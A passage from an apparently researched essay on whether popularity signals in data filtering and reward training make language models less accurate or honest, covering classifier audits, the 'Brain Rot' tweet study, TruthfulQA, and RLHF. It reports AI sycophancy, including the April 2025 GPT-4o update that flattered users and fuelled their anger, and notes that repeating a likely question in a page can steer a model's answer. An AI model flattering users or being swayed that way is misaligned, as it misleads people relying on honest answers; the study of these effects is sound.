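Topic also affected the filter's scores far more than quality did in 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether understanding ideas matters more than learning facts averaged 0.04. The filter had presumably learned which subjects are common in its good examples.

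All these results come from a copy of a filter first described in 2020. Only a third of the copy's examples of good text came from upvoted links, and none were ELI5 answers, so these results can't show how the DCLM classifier would score the same articles.

### What newer classifiers reward

Newer classifiers' scores also seem to depend on presentation, although the tests did not compare true pages with false ones. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose in each of 26 subject areas, from science to books and literature.

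Part of the problem seems to come from Llama, the language model whose ratings the classifier learned to imitate. Three people rated each of 100 pages using the instructions that FineWeb-Edu's builders had given Llama. On a scale from 0 to 5, their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

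The *Gaperon* experiment gives more direct evidence about the DCLM classifier, which ranked hidden test questions in its top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make such questions about 20 times as common in the corpus.

*Gaperon* suggests that the format of these documents explains the result. Like the classifier's good examples, they consist of a short question, a direct answer and often some brief reasoning. Because each question came with its correct answer, the result might otherwise look like a preference for accuracy.

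The classifier's arithmetic suggests that replacing a right answer with a wrong one would barely change a document's score. A 100-word document has 199 features: 100 words and 99 pairs of neighbouring words. Replacing one word in the middle changes three of them. If each new feature's weight differs from the old one by 1, the average weight changes by 3/199, or about 0.015, and the score changes by at most 0.004. Hiding the same questions with wrong answers would test this, and the ranking would probably hardly change.

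A classifier like this can still help remove junk. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted a reference set into ten groups by classifier score. As they made the filter stricter, the models trained on its output got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The filter was therefore selecting text like the highest-scoring group, which is the part of the reference set that least resembles ordinary web pages.

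In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a filter to build a large reference set, then used that set to filter the web again. A model trained on the reference set scored 50.1%, while one trained on the top 1% from the second filter scored 53.8%. Imitating the reference set therefore can't fully explain the second model's higher score. The researchers conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad data.

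If they are right, the filters probably raise average accuracy by removing spam and gibberish, but this does little to separate accurate well-written pages from inaccurate ones.

### Gains on knowledge tests

The best evidence that DCLM's filtered text does not lack facts comes from the models trained on it. Li and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models in the same way, one on text filtered by the classifier and one on text without that filtering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question and 57 subjects, the model trained on filtered text scored 38.3% and the other scored 25.5%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the model trained without the classifier showed almost no measurable knowledge. With a lower learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model), the gain was much smaller, from 25.4% to 29.2%.

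Leaked copies of exact test questions do not seem to explain the gain. When Li and colleagues removed the matches they could find from their own corpus and retrained, the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, though reworded copies may have remained. Leakage was an obvious possibility to check, especially since the classifier ranks test questions so highly. *Gaperon* estimates that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model that used DCLM text, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

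Some of the gain may reflect the format of the test rather than knowledge. Li and colleagues' usual scoring method uses only the probability the model assigns to each answer's letter, while another method compares the probabilities of the full answers. A model trained on DCLM text beat one trained on FineWeb-Edu by close to 10 points under the letter method, but the two did about equally well under the full-answer method.

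The full-answer method also separated good models poorly, so it may have hidden a real difference. But a corpus full of questions and answers could teach a model to handle multiple-choice tests without teaching it more facts. The comparison provides no evidence that using upvoted examples left DCLM with fewer facts than FineWeb-Edu, whose filter uses no votes.

MMLU scores can't show whether the filter favours accurate text. The pages it keeps could contain more correct material on exam subjects but also more popular falsehoods about diets, crime or politics. The filter could also improve scores by selecting pages with more factual claims, both true and false, as long as most claims on exam topics were true.

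People's judgments of a page's value don't predict these scores either. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to label 499 documents as useful or not for training a language model. One filter ranked a useful document above a useless one about 82% of the time, but models trained on its selection averaged only about 28.5 on the 22 tasks. Several fastText filters agreed with the annotators less often, yet models trained on their selections scored above 31. The annotators weren't asked specifically about accuracy, but the result suggests that better benchmark scores shouldn't be taken as evidence that a filter has selected pages people would consider better.

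Selecting text by links didn't improve the benchmark scores. Li and colleagues divided their web text into fifths by the PageRank of each page's host and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on the fifth with the highest PageRank scored lowest, at 26.1, and the other four scored between 26.3 and 27.3. A model trained on a random sample of all five scored 27.8.

Since each fifth did worse than the mixture, variety may matter more than how many links a site has. The differences are small, and Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary between training runs. But the result fits the finding in *Knowledge-Based Trust* that PageRank is almost unrelated to a site's accuracy.

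### Can a filter select for accuracy directly?

Builders have tried asking language models for ratings that sound closer to accuracy. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four qualities, with 250,000 pairs for each. One of the questions was which text "contains more facts and trivia". A smaller model then learned to give each text a rating $s$ such that

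$$P(B\text{ preferred to }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}.$$

A text rated 1 point above another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. The researchers rescaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1. In their most successful version, they drew texts at random with weights of $e^{s/2}$, where $s$ is the rescaled rating, instead of simply keeping the top texts. A text one standard deviation above average was 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as an average one.

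The rating measures how many facts a text seems to contain, not whether they are true. Wettig and colleagues found that the word "trivia" helped GPT-3.5 choose facts about niche topics and fictional worlds. A detailed history of an invented kingdom or a detailed but false account of a vaccine trial could therefore score well.

The effect on knowledge was small. Models trained on the selected text averaged 15.6 on two knowledge tests, compared with 14.9 for random selection and 15.7 for selection by educational value.

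In *DATAMAN*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) rate text on 14 criteria, including one called "accuracy". They had GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion, at a cost of $13,858, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict the ratings. The model matched GPT-4 on nearly 80% of the ratings not used in training.

The researchers found the criteria by asking GPT-4 why some texts were unusually easy or hard for a language model to predict. This is a doubtful way to find criteria for factual accuracy, since a popular myth can be very easy to predict. They checked their instructions on only 20 documents, ten clearly good and ten clearly bad. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority more than 95% of the time, but the test was too easy to show much about how it would rate a well-written but false page.

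*Gaperon*'s own classifier comes closer to rating accuracy. One of the six criteria for labelling its training examples covers factual reliability and the use of credible sources. But each example gets a single overall label of low, medium or high, so good grammar and clear organisation can make up for errors. The resulting models did worse than comparable ones on benchmarks, while an AI judge tended to prefer the writing of the versions trained mostly on the filtered data. Neither result isolates the effect of including accuracy in the criteria.

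All these methods rate a page using a model that has only the page and what it learned in training, so they mostly measure whether the page looks factual. The model can reject a claim that the sun orbits the earth because it has learned otherwise. But if a page reports the result of an obscure medical trial, the model may have nothing to compare it with, and has to rely on signs such as precise numbers, named sources and a measured tone. It may also have learned the same misconceptions as the page's author.

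The smaller models that do most of the scoring have even less information for judging accuracy. *Gaperon*'s classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a page, so it can't detect errors further down. Scoring 6.5 billion documents took about 2,800 GPU-hours, or roughly 1.6 milliseconds per document, which is too little time to look anything up.

Information from outside the page can fill this gap. Examples include the comparisons between sites in Knowledge-Based Trust and lists of retracted papers, whose text may still look convincing.

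Removing retracted papers would take little effort, but it would affect very little text. At the 0.02% rate that Brembs and colleagues gave, a collection of 40 million papers, like Dolma's, would contain around 8,000 retracted ones. Articles that repeated a claim before its retraction would stay in the corpus unless the builder traced them.

### How to audit a filter

A builder could measure a filter's preference for accuracy with true and false versions of the same page:

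1. Draw random pages from the text that reaches the filter, and have fact-checkers keep those whose main claims are true.
2. Write four versions of each page: true and plain, true and lively, false and plain, and false and lively. The false versions change the main claim and everything that depends on it, but keep the topic, length and layout. Rewriting the true versions as well prevents signs of editing from giving the false ones away.
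3. Have fact-checkers confirm which versions are true, and have other readers check that each true version matches its false partner in style.
4. Score every version with the real classifier and apply the real cut-off. For DCLM, this is the score that the top 10% of the original pool reaches.

A difference in average scores has no effect on the corpus if the same pages pass the cut-off. For a filter that repeats its best pages, like Olmo 3's, a test would need to count how many times each version enters the corpus.

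Suppose an audit of 1,000 pages gave these invented pass rates:

| Version | Plain | Lively |
|---|---|---|
| True | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| False | 7.6% | 15.5% |

Making a page lively roughly doubles its chance of passing, while making it false barely changes that chance. Among the plain versions, 80 true pages and 76 false ones pass. The true and false versions of most pages would both pass or both fail, so only pages whose two versions get different results are evidence of a preference. If ten pages pass only in the true version and six only in the false one, chance could easily explain the difference. Testing more pages near the cut-off would produce more of these differing results, but the builder would then have to reweight them to estimate pass rates for the whole pool.

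These pass rates don't yet show whether the filter makes the corpus more accurate. That also depends on how often true and false pages are lively before filtering. Suppose that 90% of pages in the pool are true and that 40% of the true pages are lively, so 11.2% of true pages pass. The filter's effect then depends on the false pages:

| Share of false pages that are lively | Share of false pages that pass | True pages after filtering |
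|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.2% | 91.7% |
| 40% | 10.8% | 90.4% |
| 70% | 13.1% | 88.5% |

The same classifier raises accuracy in the first two cases and lowers it in the third. To find out which case applies, the builder would need fact-checkers to rate a second random sample of pages, this time without rewriting them.

The second sample would also show a benefit that matched pairs exclude by design. If accurate pages on the real web tend to cite more sources, and the classifier gives higher scores to pages with more citations, the filter could make the selected text more accurate even though it scores a true page and its false copy the same.

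## Does training on popular text make a model less accurate?

A filter that makes a corpus less accurate may not reduce a model's accuracy to the same degree. The model might be unaffected by a small excess of false pages, or learn to tell reliable pages from unreliable ones. Researchers could measure the effect directly by training the same model twice, once on text selected by votes and once on text selected without them, and comparing how often each version makes true statements. No one seems to have published such an experiment. In the closest one, researchers trained models on popular tweets but tested their reasoning, reading and behaviour, not their truthfulness.

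### The "Brain Rot" experiment

"Brain rot" is slang for the harm that trivial online content supposedly does to people's minds. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They built two training sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023. The popular set contained short posts (under 30 tokens) with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained long posts (over 100 tokens) with no reactions.

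The researchers used four chat models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to predict the next word, as in pretraining, making three passes through a training set. This makes a chat model worse at following instructions, so they then tuned each one again on 5,000 instructions with answers. The table gives the models' scores on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

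| Model | Control posts, with reasoning | Popular posts, with reasoning | Control posts, no reasoning | Popular posts, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 46.2 | 37.7 |

The fall from 72.1% to 57.2% featured in the paper's summary is for Llama 3 alone. With reasoning, the other three models lost about 4 to 7 points. Llama was also unusually sensitive on a personality questionnaire, where its psychopathy score was 39.7 after the control posts and 75.7 after the popular ones. No other model's score passed 13.

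These figures come from the paper's October 2026 revision. In the original version, control posts could have up to 500 reactions, and Llama's control score was 74.9%. The revision restricted the control set to posts without reactions, which should have raised this score if every increase in popularity did harm. The score fell slightly instead, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

### Popularity, length or any extra training?

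The two sets differ in length as well as popularity, so Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on posts selected by popularity alone or by length alone. For comparison, they used random tweets and C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. RULER, in the last column, tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

| Text used for the extra training | ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | RULER |
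|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts | 75.2 | 90.1 |
| Long posts without reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Posts without reactions | 70.7 | 83.9 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Short posts | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| Short popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |
| Popular posts | 54.1 | 70.2 |

Every kind of extra training lowered Llama's scores, even training on ordinary web pages from C4. After training on short popular posts, Llama scored 20 points below the original model on ARC-Challenge, but only about 9 points below the version trained on C4.

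Popularity by itself seems to have harmed reasoning. Training on posts with more than 500 reactions led to a score of 54.1%, against 70.7% for posts with none. (The conference submission, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, swaps these two labels in one sentence, which the revision corrects.) Training on short posts led to about the same score as training on random posts or web pages, so shortness alone can't explain the low score. On RULER, popularity and length both seem to have mattered. Popular posts led to a score 13.7 points lower than posts without reactions, and short posts to a score 16.9 points lower than long posts.

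The popular posts weren't obviously worse written. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, labelled posts as junk or high-quality, and its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. In the conference version, the correlation between a post's popularity and these labels was only 0.065. Xing and colleagues also compared models trained on the posts labelled junk with models trained on those labelled high-quality. With reasoning, training on junk lowered Llama's score by 8.9 points and the other models' scores by less than 3.

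That comparison is the closest the study comes to varying accuracy. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini listed conspiracy theories and misleading claims as signs of junk, and accurate, well-sourced information as a sign of quality. They also covered clickbait, spam and boasting about holidays, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of false claims. But it suggests that popular tweets harmed these models through something other than low accuracy.

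Short popular posts had a more negative tone and contained more anger than the control posts, and popular posts presumably also differ in their authors and topics. The experiment shows that training on these posts lowered scores, but it does not show which of their properties was responsible. The conference version of the paper called data quality "a causal driver" of the decline. The revision makes a weaker claim, that the social effects of data "could be" one, and its new subtitle calls the work a pilot study.

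### Did the models lose knowledge?

Most of Llama's additional errors came from answering without reasoning. After training on short popular posts, it got 501 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions wrong, and about 75% of those wrong answers included no reasoning. After training on short posts chosen regardless of popularity, it got 402 wrong, and about 30% of those answers included no reasoning.

Factual errors made up 12% of the failures (about 59 answers) for the model trained on popular posts and 33% (about 134 answers) for the other model. The first model probably made fewer identifiable factual errors only because it seldom wrote any reasoning that could contain them.

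The scores without reasoning are a better guide to how much knowledge the models retained. Llama lost 4.6 points without reasoning, compared with 14.9 with it. The average loss across the four models was about 4 points without reasoning and 7.5 with it. Qwen3 4B, however, lost more without reasoning. None of the tests measured whether the models had become more likely to repeat popular falsehoods.

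The conditions were also much harsher than in a typical corpus. The popular posts were roughly the top 3% of tweets, whereas WebText accepted any page with 3 karma. The researchers used these posts in the final stage of training, which contained nothing else in the most extreme condition. When they mixed in control posts, the damage shrank quickly. Llama scored 64.1% when 80% of the tokens came from popular posts, 69.3% when half did, and 71.2% when a fifth did, which is less than a point below the control. By comparison, all the Reddit text in Dolma makes up only about 3% of the corpus.

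A quality classifier trained on upvoted text can affect far more of a corpus than that. But the pages it selects resemble friendly explanations and answers to instructions, which give a model more examples of reasoning than viral tweets do. The experiment is therefore good evidence against updating a chat model only on popular tweets, but weak evidence about filters like DCLM's.

### Learning popular myths

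Popular text that is wrong poses a different problem, because a model that has learned its training text well can repeat the myths in it. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is highly likely given the model's training text. Errors in multiplying large numbers are usually not imitative, since no particular wrong answer is common on the web. Better training should make those errors rarer but could make imitative falsehoods more common.

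TruthfulQA is a test with 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

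Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

The scoring rules explain part of this, because they count empty answers as truthful and small models gave more of them. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between prewritten answers. The wording of the questions doesn't seem to be the cause, because larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia.

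GPT-2, one of the four model families in the test, was trained on WebText. Its scores are not a good measure of the effect of Reddit votes because the families differ in too many other ways. GPT-Neo/J's corpus also contained pages from upvoted Reddit links, so it can't serve as a vote-free comparison. The results show that models can learn myths from the web, but not that popularity-based filters make this worse.

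### What has happened to that result

Larger models no longer tend to be less truthful. Within a year, DeepMind reported that its model Chinchilla chose the true answer to 43.6% of the multiple-choice questions, up from 29.5% for its older model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but had trained on more than four times as much text from much the same collection. Neither model had learned from human feedback, so Chinchilla was more truthful because it had learned better from web text. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the theory of imitative falsehoods.

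Post-training made a larger difference. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training with human feedback, and much better afterwards. Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models, those trained with more computation had more correct beliefs, which is consistent with this improvement.

TruthfulQA has become a poor test of new models. Its questions have been public since 2021, so they are probably in many training corpora. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules applied to the answer options, without using the question, could identify the right answer for nearly 80% of the multiple-choice questions. A high score today could come from real knowledge, memorised answers or clues in the options.

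The idea of imitative falsehoods is still useful for estimating what a biased filter could do. The earlier formula from Mohri and colleagues gives the right answer's probability after a filter has kept wrong pages $q$ times as often as right ones. If the right answer starts with a share of $P$ of the relevant text and has one popular rival, the model's most likely answer, which TruthfulQA scores, is wrong after filtering if

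$$\frac{P}{P+(1-P)q}<\frac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P<\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

With a $q$ of 1.4, as in the earlier example where accuracy and persuasiveness were opposed, the threshold is 58%. The filter turns a right answer into a wrong one only when between 50% and 58% of the relevant text was right before filtering. Below 50%, the model would have been wrong even without the filter, and above 58% it still answers correctly. A biased filter could therefore do real harm on contested topics while barely changing a model's score on a broad test of facts. If the model instead sampled its answers according to their probabilities, the harm would be spread across more questions but would be smaller for each one.

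### Which web pages convince a model?

Models also process popular text after training, when they search the web to answer a question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages with conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model two paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer using only these. A paragraph's win rate was how often the model gave the answer it supported when it was paired with opposing paragraphs, with each pair shown in both orders. For Llama 2, one of the five models they tested, the data covered 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

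A paragraph's relevance to the question affected its win rate much more than its style did. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective generally had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding a line that began "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised the win rate substantially, although the line gave no new evidence.

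References and a neutral tone, which tend to make people trust text more, therefore did not have the same effect on these models. This partly protects the models against falsehoods written in a scholarly style, but it also means that careful sourcing gives an accurate page no advantage. Anyone who wants to influence a model's answer can simply repeat the likely question in their text, as many pages written for search engines already do.

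The experiment can't show how often the models reached the truth, because many of its questions have no settled answer. It also hid each page's address, so the models couldn't use a site's reputation. One of the main patterns was that a paragraph's similarity to the question strongly predicted the models' choices, but this didn't hold for GPT-4, probably the strongest model in the study. Newer models may rely even less on relevance.

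*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested reliability more directly by giving a language model different kinds of evidence and measuring both its answers and its confidence. When the evidence was unreliable but happened to point to the right answer, the model used it and became more accurate, but its confidence did not properly reflect the unreliability. Irrelevant evidence generally made the model less confident, even though it should have made no difference.

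Both studies tested how models use text given to them in a prompt. During pretraining, a model processes thousands of pages on the same subject and can compare them, so it has a better chance of learning which kinds of page are usually right.

### Learning which sources to trust

Nitish Joshi and colleagues argued in 2023 that models learn to recognise truthful sources. Encyclopedias, scientific papers and careful journalists share features of style and content, and they tend to be right about many subjects. A model could group them into what the researchers call a truthful persona, then imitate that persona on a subject where it has seen both true and false claims.

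Two pieces of evidence suggest that models learn to imitate a group of truthful sources. A simple classifier could use a model's internal activity while it processed a question to predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be true. Training a model on true answers to some questions also made it more truthful about unrelated topics. In a simpler experiment with arithmetic, truthfulness spread to new cases only when the training text came from sources that were reliable across several subjects. If every source had been right about some things and wrong about others, the model would have had no truthful group to imitate.

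An example shows how this could overcome a popular myth. Of 50 invented pages about broken mirrors, 20 come from careful sources and 18 of those are right. Only 2 of the other 30 are right. Overall, 40% of the pages are right, so a model that ignored sources would repeat the myth. If the model gives pages from careful sources five times as much weight, the right answer's share becomes

$$\frac{18\times5+2}{20\times5+30}=\frac{92}{130}\approx 71\%.$$

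Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can also learn to absorb more from sources that have proved reliable. They trained a model on statements that linked invented names to famous people. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags, and only statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text. When the model later learned new statements, it made more use of those with the first tag, although nothing in the new text showed that they were true. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn from each source without anyone training it to.

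On the real web, a site's address could serve as the tag. Tianyu Gao and colleagues (2025) put each page's address in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one on standard tests with 33% less data. Adding an address to a question could also steer the finished model. For example, an invented address that suggested a quiz site improved its answers to general knowledge questions. These tests show that the model had connected addresses with the kind of text found there, but they didn't measure whether it had learned to distrust unreliable sites.

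This work gives some reason to think that a moderate popularity bias would do less damage than you would expect from the share of false pages. But a model can learn only whether a source agrees with other text, so it has no protection against a myth that nearly every source repeats.

A filter can also remove the differences that a model needs to recognise reliable sources. If a classifier favours one style, the unreliable pages it keeps will tend to be those that look most like reliable ones. The corpus might then contain fewer false pages, but each would be harder to distinguish from a true one. Keeping each page's URL in the training data would preserve a clue to its reliability that doesn't depend on style.

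### Would a large model do better with no filter?

The more radical answer is to stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the text. The strictest, the full DCLM pipeline, kept 2.1% and was the only one of the five that relied partly on votes.

The smallest models did better on filtered text, however long they trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample, but this took longer when the sample was larger. To do better than with a moderately strict filter, a model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion.

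Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to a 240-trillion-token archive of Common Crawl and estimate that unfiltered text would produce a better model than filtered text at around $10^{30}$ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. At 600 tokens per parameter, as one of their forecasts assumes, this would mean training a model of about 17 trillion parameters on the archive about 40 times over. That would take some 2,000 times as much computation as the largest training run they cite, and ten times as much as a forecast they quote for 2030.

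Until then, builders still have good reason to filter, because a fixed budget lets them train a model on only part of the web. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports an experiment with Gemma 3 models of several sizes, each trained on 172 billion tokens. Models trained on text chosen by a filter based on a language model's ratings did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample from the same web datasets.

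The unfiltered text probably did better because every filter throws away useful text. Filters that only removed repetitive pages or pages in other languages also did worse than the whole sample, so the result doesn't show that votes had biased DCLM's selection. A strict filter can make a model less accurate even if it treats true and false pages alike, because it may discard every page on an obscure subject.

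If builders stopped filtering, they would remove any bias that votes add through a filter, but popular claims would still appear on more pages than unpopular ones. Mohri and colleagues counted pages related to exam questions and found that supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in all four subjects. The same count for the myths in TruthfulQA would be more informative, because false pages might be in the majority for those myths.

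Large models' tolerance for junk may not extend to such pages. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text separately from good text, so learning one doesn't interfere with the other. They prove this for a simple linear model, assuming that the inputs for different tasks don't overlap. Random strings of letters nearly meet this assumption because they look nothing like normal writing.

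A model may be unable to tell a persuasive false page from a true one, because both answer the same question and may do so in the same style. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough of its training text named Copenhagen. A larger model would not help if nothing distinguished those pages from the correct ones. Source addresses could distinguish them, but only if the false claim came mainly from particular sites.

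## Does rewarding popularity make models less honest?

A popularity filter changes the text a model is trained on, while a popularity reward changes which outputs training reinforces. Only the reward acts directly on honesty, the match between a model's statements and what it represents as true.

A popular myth in the corpus changes both what a model says and what it believes, whereas post-training may change only its statements. In post-training, the model writes an answer, a person or a preference model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score depends only on the answer. If shoppers give higher scores when the model tells them a phone is waterproof, the model learns to say so, even though it may still represent the phone as not waterproof.

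A popularity filter could affect honesty indirectly. If it fills the corpus with confident, pleasing text, the model learns to write that way by default, and later training that rewards popularity starts from a stronger tendency to do so.

### Upvotes in preference models

The votes that builders use in filters can also serve as rewards. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained preference models on pairs of texts from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow), Reddit and Wikipedia. For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer the score

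$$\text{score}=\text{round}\big(\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})\big)+\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted it}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Answers with a negative vote total got −1. The researchers then drew two answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher one as better. Suppose a question has three answers:

| Answer | Upvotes | Accepted | log₂(1 + upvotes) | Score |
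|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Yes | 3.00 | 4 |
| B | 12 | No | 3.70 | 4 |
| C | 30 | No | 4.95 | 5 |

Answers A and B tie, so they can't form a pair, and C beats both. If A is correct and C is lively but wrong, the preference model learns to favour the wrong answer. An asker accepting an answer counts for about as much as doubling its votes. The margin doesn't matter, because a pair records only which answer won.

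In each Reddit pair, the comment with more upvotes was labelled the better one. The forums included ELI5, so some of the votes came from the same forum as those behind the DCLM classifier. Unlike that classifier, the preference model is trained on pairs of comments from the same thread, so it can learn directly what separates popular answers from unpopular ones. The Wikipedia pairs are closer to a check on accuracy, because they compare a passage before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism, a category that includes misleading edits.

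Training preference models on these pairs first reduced the number of human ratings they needed later. With 500 rated pairs for the final stage, only models with more than about a billion parameters clearly benefited. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller. The tests covered summaries, common sense and moral judgments, so they don't show whether the preference models favoured true or honest answers.

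The final stage may have changed some of what the models learned from voters' tastes. The preference models did better when the first stage labelled each text as good or bad instead of ranking the pair. With 500 rated pairs, the improvement was about 5 percentage points. Askell and colleagues suggest that rankings learned from one source often have to be "unlearned" to fit the next.

### What preference models overvalue

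Preference models can exaggerate small tendencies in the ratings they learn from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or more full of jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. Four preference models and groups of three human raters then chose between the two versions. The preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

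The researchers looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the preference models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The preference models had apparently learned to favour jargon much more strongly than people did.

People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the four preference models chose it about as often. Large chatbots acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers increasingly use such judges in place of human raters, so the chatbots' result could matter more than the preference models'.

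Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure truth or honesty. A vague answer can be entirely true and is hard to prove wrong, so rewarding vagueness could reduce the number of false statements a model makes while making it less informative.

### How a reward changes a model's answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when training uses such scores. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ from $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ to

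$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. The reward reweights answers that the model could already give. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every answer that agrees scores 1 point more than every answer that corrects it. The share of agreeing answers then depends heavily on where the model started:

| Agreeing answers before | After, $\beta=1$ | After, $\beta=2$ |
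|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% |

If a popularity-based filter moved a model from the second row to the first by selecting pleasing text for pretraining, the same reward would produce far more false agreement. Nobody has measured whether such filters have this effect.

If corrections score higher, the same formula makes agreement rarer. To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint of a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available preference models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

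They next had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with the mistake more often on questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. This experiment measured false statements but not dishonesty, because the researchers did not check what the model itself represented as true.

Raters may reward agreement with a mistaken claim because it seems supportive or because they believe the claim too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. On Stack Exchange, the asker chooses which answer to accept, while most upvotes come from other readers. If the conjecture is right, upvotes could be a safer reward than acceptance, at least on topics where other readers know more than the asker.

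### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Its training used a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave to answers to their own questions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

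The thumbs data was probably only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Such a trial is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because users may like sycophantic answers. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

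OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" suggests dishonesty, but neither it nor the later statement reports measuring false claims or the model's beliefs. The episode is good evidence that approval signals can make a deployed model more flattering, but only suggestive evidence that they can make it less honest.

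### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less accurate. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two messages written from the same source.

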